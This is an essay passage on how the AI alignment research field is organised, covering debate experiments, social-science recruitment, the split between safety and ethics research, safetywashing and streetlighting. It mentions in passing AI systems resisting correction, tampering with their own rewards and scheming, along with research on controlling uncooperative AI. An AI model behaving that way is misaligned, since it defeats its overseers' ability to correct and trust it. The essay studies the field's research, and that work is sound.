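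In a debate about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell then let the judge ask questions throughout a second debate, and every judge who saw it identified the honest debater. These trials were too few and too informal to show that debate works. They do suggest that the rules of a conversation affect whether judges identify the honest debater, which people who study conversation could investigate.

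Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, objected in *Social scientists interested in AI safety* that readers had taken the title too broadly. Gates had the right training for the work and estimated that the field had room for at most two such people a year. An applicant for one post at DeepMind reported being asked early on about neural networks and coding, but not about research on people. Gates preferred to recruit from mathematics and theory, and would have found the case for other disciplines more convincing if more of the best researchers had come from the social sciences.

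Gates was probably right about the jobs, but vacancies only show what laboratories pay for, which may be too little. Language models can now debate in ordinary English, so researchers no longer need human stand-ins, but they still need to know how well people judge debates, and few seem to be studying that. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Only about 24 of the papers (1.1 per cent) included a study of people.

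Fellowships let researchers from other fields try alignment before anyone creates a permanent job for them. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) invited ecologists, linguists, sociologists and legal theorists, among others, to its first summer programme in 2022. According to PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, 20 fellows spent three months working with experienced alignment researchers. The organisation, now called PrincInt, offered $4,000 a month and help with housing for its 2026 summer programme in London. A winter programme in Cape Town also recruits philosophers. ValuesLab pays students $2,500 for a semester's research on AI, values and philosophy.

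PIBBSS reports that former fellows have gone on to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, but not how many left the field. The fellowship's design is still more promising than a mixed meeting. In the Harvard experiment, 90 minutes together did not help pairs from different clinical areas, whereas a fellow and a mentor have three months and a project to finish. The narrower, more technical Iliad fellowship is a joint programme with PIBBSS, so the people involved evidently consider breadth and focus compatible.

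### Adding other harms

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to treating AI safety mainly as protection against existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They think this framing may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public a false picture of the field, and lead people who doubt predictions of such a catastrophe to oppose safety measures in general.

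Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to show that the field is already broader. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, and they sorted the papers by eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as AI systems resisting correction or tampering with their own rewards. Some papers in this group discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and software safe.

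The search partly determined this result. The reviewers looked for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", so they found a lot of work on robust classifiers. They removed papers that gave no safety motive, which helps, but they also left out online forums, where much early alignment work appeared. The review shows that many engineers do safety research without thinking about extinction, but it doesn't show whether they are working on the same problem as alignment researchers.

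In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a biased decision or a catastrophe. Their best example is a language model that produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs. Both result from the contents of its training text, so researchers who study one problem have good reason to follow work on the other.

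One worry about this definition is that catastrophic risks would get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on them would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, which is the only reason it should. This is a good answer if funders can make that comparison, but nobody can yet measure how much a theorem about future systems reduces the chance of a catastrophe, while a researcher can measure how often a hiring program rejects qualified people. A committee that ranks projects by demonstrated benefit would tend to choose the hiring study even if the theorem mattered more.

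Andrew Critch defends breadth on other grounds in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*. He argues that whether any technical field, including alignment, helps humanity depends on who uses its results. A method that makes an AI system obey its operator would also work for a dictator. An alignment researcher could accept this and leave the politics to specialists, but then someone has to make sure the specialists exist and the two groups talk.

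### The gap between safety and ethics research

The two groups seem to write few papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored papers and authors by their mix of safety and ethics terms and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

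By their count, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. The connections between the two fields also depended on a small number of people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking the fields.

The divide is probably real but smaller than it looks from these figures. A joint paper counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it, so the scoring itself tends to put co-authors on the same side. Half of the researchers in the network had used terms from both lists. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the chains. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which some researchers have very many co-authors.

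Their figures for how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors connects are also less clear-cut than the headline.

| Length of chain | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the researchers had been labelled at random, chains of up to five steps would have connected about 21.5 per cent of ethics–safety pairs, so there is some separation between the two groups. But at that distance, an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The ethics literature is itself loosely connected.

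Silva and Oduro found a clearer difference in what the two fields study. About 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that their definitions usually count work on social bias as ethics, which explains part of the difference. The definitions don't so easily explain why 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated measurements and fewer than 1 per cent used evidence from deployed systems.

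Critics of the focus on existential risk often argue that it diverts money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, has replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro quote him and answer that whoever defines a catastrophe decides whose suffering counts as catastrophic. Tegmark's point justifies having some people work on preventing extinction, but not everyone.

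The conference figures give limited support to the charge that safety research diverts attention from ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers between 2020 and 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, however, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent. Paper counts are also a poor measure of funding and political attention, which matter more to the critics.

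Engineers complain in turn that calls for justice or inclusion rarely specify what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark that requires a model to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and to treat different groups equally. This proposal is more useful than another joint conference because engineers could test whether a model fails either requirement.

### Relabelled work

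A vague aim makes it easier for people to relabel their existing work as alignment. Shannon complained in 1956 that researchers were borrowing the prestige of information theory in this way. The modern word for this is "safetywashing", the title of a 2022 forum post by Adam Scholl.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for evidence of safetywashing in benchmarks, in a paper also called *Safetywashing*. They tested dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. A company's new model might score 80 on a safety test where its old one scored 60. If every model as capable as the new one scores about 80, the company can announce progress on safety when it has only built a more capable model. Ren and colleagues want researchers to look for safety improvements that don't simply come with capability, though they warn that a benchmark unrelated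 to capability isn't necessarily a good one.

Dan Hendrycks replied to Scholl by recommending a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces existential risk. Another reader objected that people can find such an explanation for most AI papers, so the questionnaire might encourage researchers to relabel their work.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that companies can exploit a narrow definition too. A company can say that safety is only about future catastrophes to resist rules about the harm its products do now. A reader of *Beware safety washing* adds that some researchers work on nearer dangers because they sincerely think existential risk is remote, not to mislead anyone. Both replies are fair. It is difficult to relabel other work as safety research when there is a test that some work would fail. A broad field can have such tests, but it needs more of them than a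 narrow one, and people who can apply them.

### Ideas that lose accuracy

*The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) ranks ways of spreading a message by how much of the original survives. Vaughan was writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Ideas with many connected parts are especially at risk. If each retelling keeps 90 per cent of an argument, less than half is left after seven retellings. Something similar happened when Lewin passed on the idea of feedback but left out the goal and the size of the correction.

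The essay *An argument for broad and inclusive "mindset-focused EA"* argues the opposite by analogy. A thinker in a society indifferent to science could gather a small academy of exceptional researchers or try to make everyone more receptive to science. The essay favours the wider effort, partly because it would eventually bring more people into advanced work too. But that takes time, and the newcomers would still need someone to teach them the details.

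How much an idea is distorted as it spreads also depends on its form. A slogan changes easily, but newcomers can check a definition or an experiment against the original. Psychologists received Shannon's formula intact, even when they drew poor conclusions from it. Vaughan's argument therefore supports writing problems down exactly more than it supports keeping people out.

### Failures that researchers can see

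In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when its sensors may be misleading. She correctly sees that she is making no progress and leaves for another subject. Bob studies debate, produces small results and gets another grant. If funders reward visible progress, the field fills with people like Bob, even if everyone is honest.

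Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the skill of a physics PhD and put them in a community mostly separate from the existing one. Nate Soares similarly argues that most current research neglects the hardest part of the problem. He expects a system's abilities to extend suddenly to new areas while its alignment does not, so success with weaker systems may reveal little about stronger ones. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) also warn that methods that work on present systems but fail on stronger ones could create a false sense of security.

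Leopold Aschenbrenner had already argued for experiments over theory in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He doubted the mathematical approach of Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, because almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often crude ones, and he expected alignment to be similar. A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of solvable problems. Another found Wentworth's account of the incentives insightful but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity.

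The conference data fit Wentworth's complaint in one respect. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers, 1.3 per cent of the safety total, on controlling uncooperative AI systems, detecting scheming, testing for dangerous capabilities or preventing biological misuse. But companies and non-profits publish much of this work outside these conferences, and some of the 761 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may help with the same problems.

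Ray Solomonoff had noticed a related incentive at Dartmouth, where he thought people chose impressive problems to please sponsors, while Wentworth thinks researchers now choose easy ones. In both cases the funder sees a result but can't tell whether it advances the larger goal. A young field therefore needs problems where failure is easy to see and resembles failure at the larger goal. The Logic Theorist's failures were easy to see, because it either found a proof or didn't, but its successes turned out to reveal little about general intelligence.

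Irving and Askell came close to meeting both conditions. They wanted to test judges on questions that the experimenter could answer and the judge could not. A judge who believes the dishonest debater has clearly failed, much as people might when supervising an AI system that knows more than they do. The best argument for focus therefore supports some of the work that needs social scientists.

### How far the 1950s are a guide

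Alignment is a far larger field than AI was in 1956. Solomonoff listed twenty people at Dartmouth, while Roytburg and Miller counted more than 20,000 authors writing on AI safety and ethics. AI was then small enough that a few people could influence its direction by choosing a name, starting three laboratories and training the first students. No single meeting now has that much influence, so organisers should expect a guest list or a new name to matter less than they did at Dartmouth.

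Researchers can now also study deployed systems. The Macy group discussed neurosis and arms races with almost no data, and its members often shared only a vocabulary. A sociologist and an engineer who disagree today about whether a chatbot manipulates people can examine its conversations or run an experiment. Such evidence could remove one of the main weaknesses of broad meetings in the 1940s, but so far few safety papers at the main conferences use it.

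Commercial interests make the lesson about patrons more important. IBM and Bell Laboratories lent researchers to Dartmouth but were not racing to sell thinking machines. Many alignment researchers now work for companies that are racing to sell them. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who hears two theories of the risk and adopts the one that lets the company continue, after which an even more convenient version spreads through the company. Even a reviewer who disliked his post agreed that laboratories have an incentive to believe alignment is easy. A narrow agenda does not protect against this, because a company can choose the agenda. ARPA's support for symbolic AI had a similar effect and required no bad faith.

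Today's government involvement has no close parallel in either founding meeting. Foundations paid for both, and neither group advised ministers on how to regulate an industry. The British AI Safety Institute helped run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the reviewers included civil society groups as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu. Governments have to consider workers, patients and courts, so they need broad advice even if the research they fund is narrow. We can't tell from the history of cybernetics how to organise that advice, but we can see the danger of relying on one sponsor, because von Foerster's laboratory did not last long after it lost the Air Force's support.

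The largest difference from the earlier fields may be that alignment researchers have less time. Neural networks fell out of favour around 1970 and recovered in the 1980s, and researchers are still rediscovering ideas from cybernetics. If very powerful AI systems are only a few years away, alignment researchers can't count on a later generation to correct their mistakes. They also can't wait for new university departments like those that gave AI its advantage over cybernetics, because departments take many years to build.

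Short timelines usually favour focus, and they count against meetings held mainly to develop a common language, since the Macy group was still appealing for better communication after three years. But short timelines also make it more dangerous to bet on a single approach, because there may be no time to revive the abandoned ones. Irving and Askell valued negative results because learning early that a method fails leaves time to try another. Together, these points favour work on several precisely defined problems, each with its own specialists, over a single shared agenda or a general conversation.
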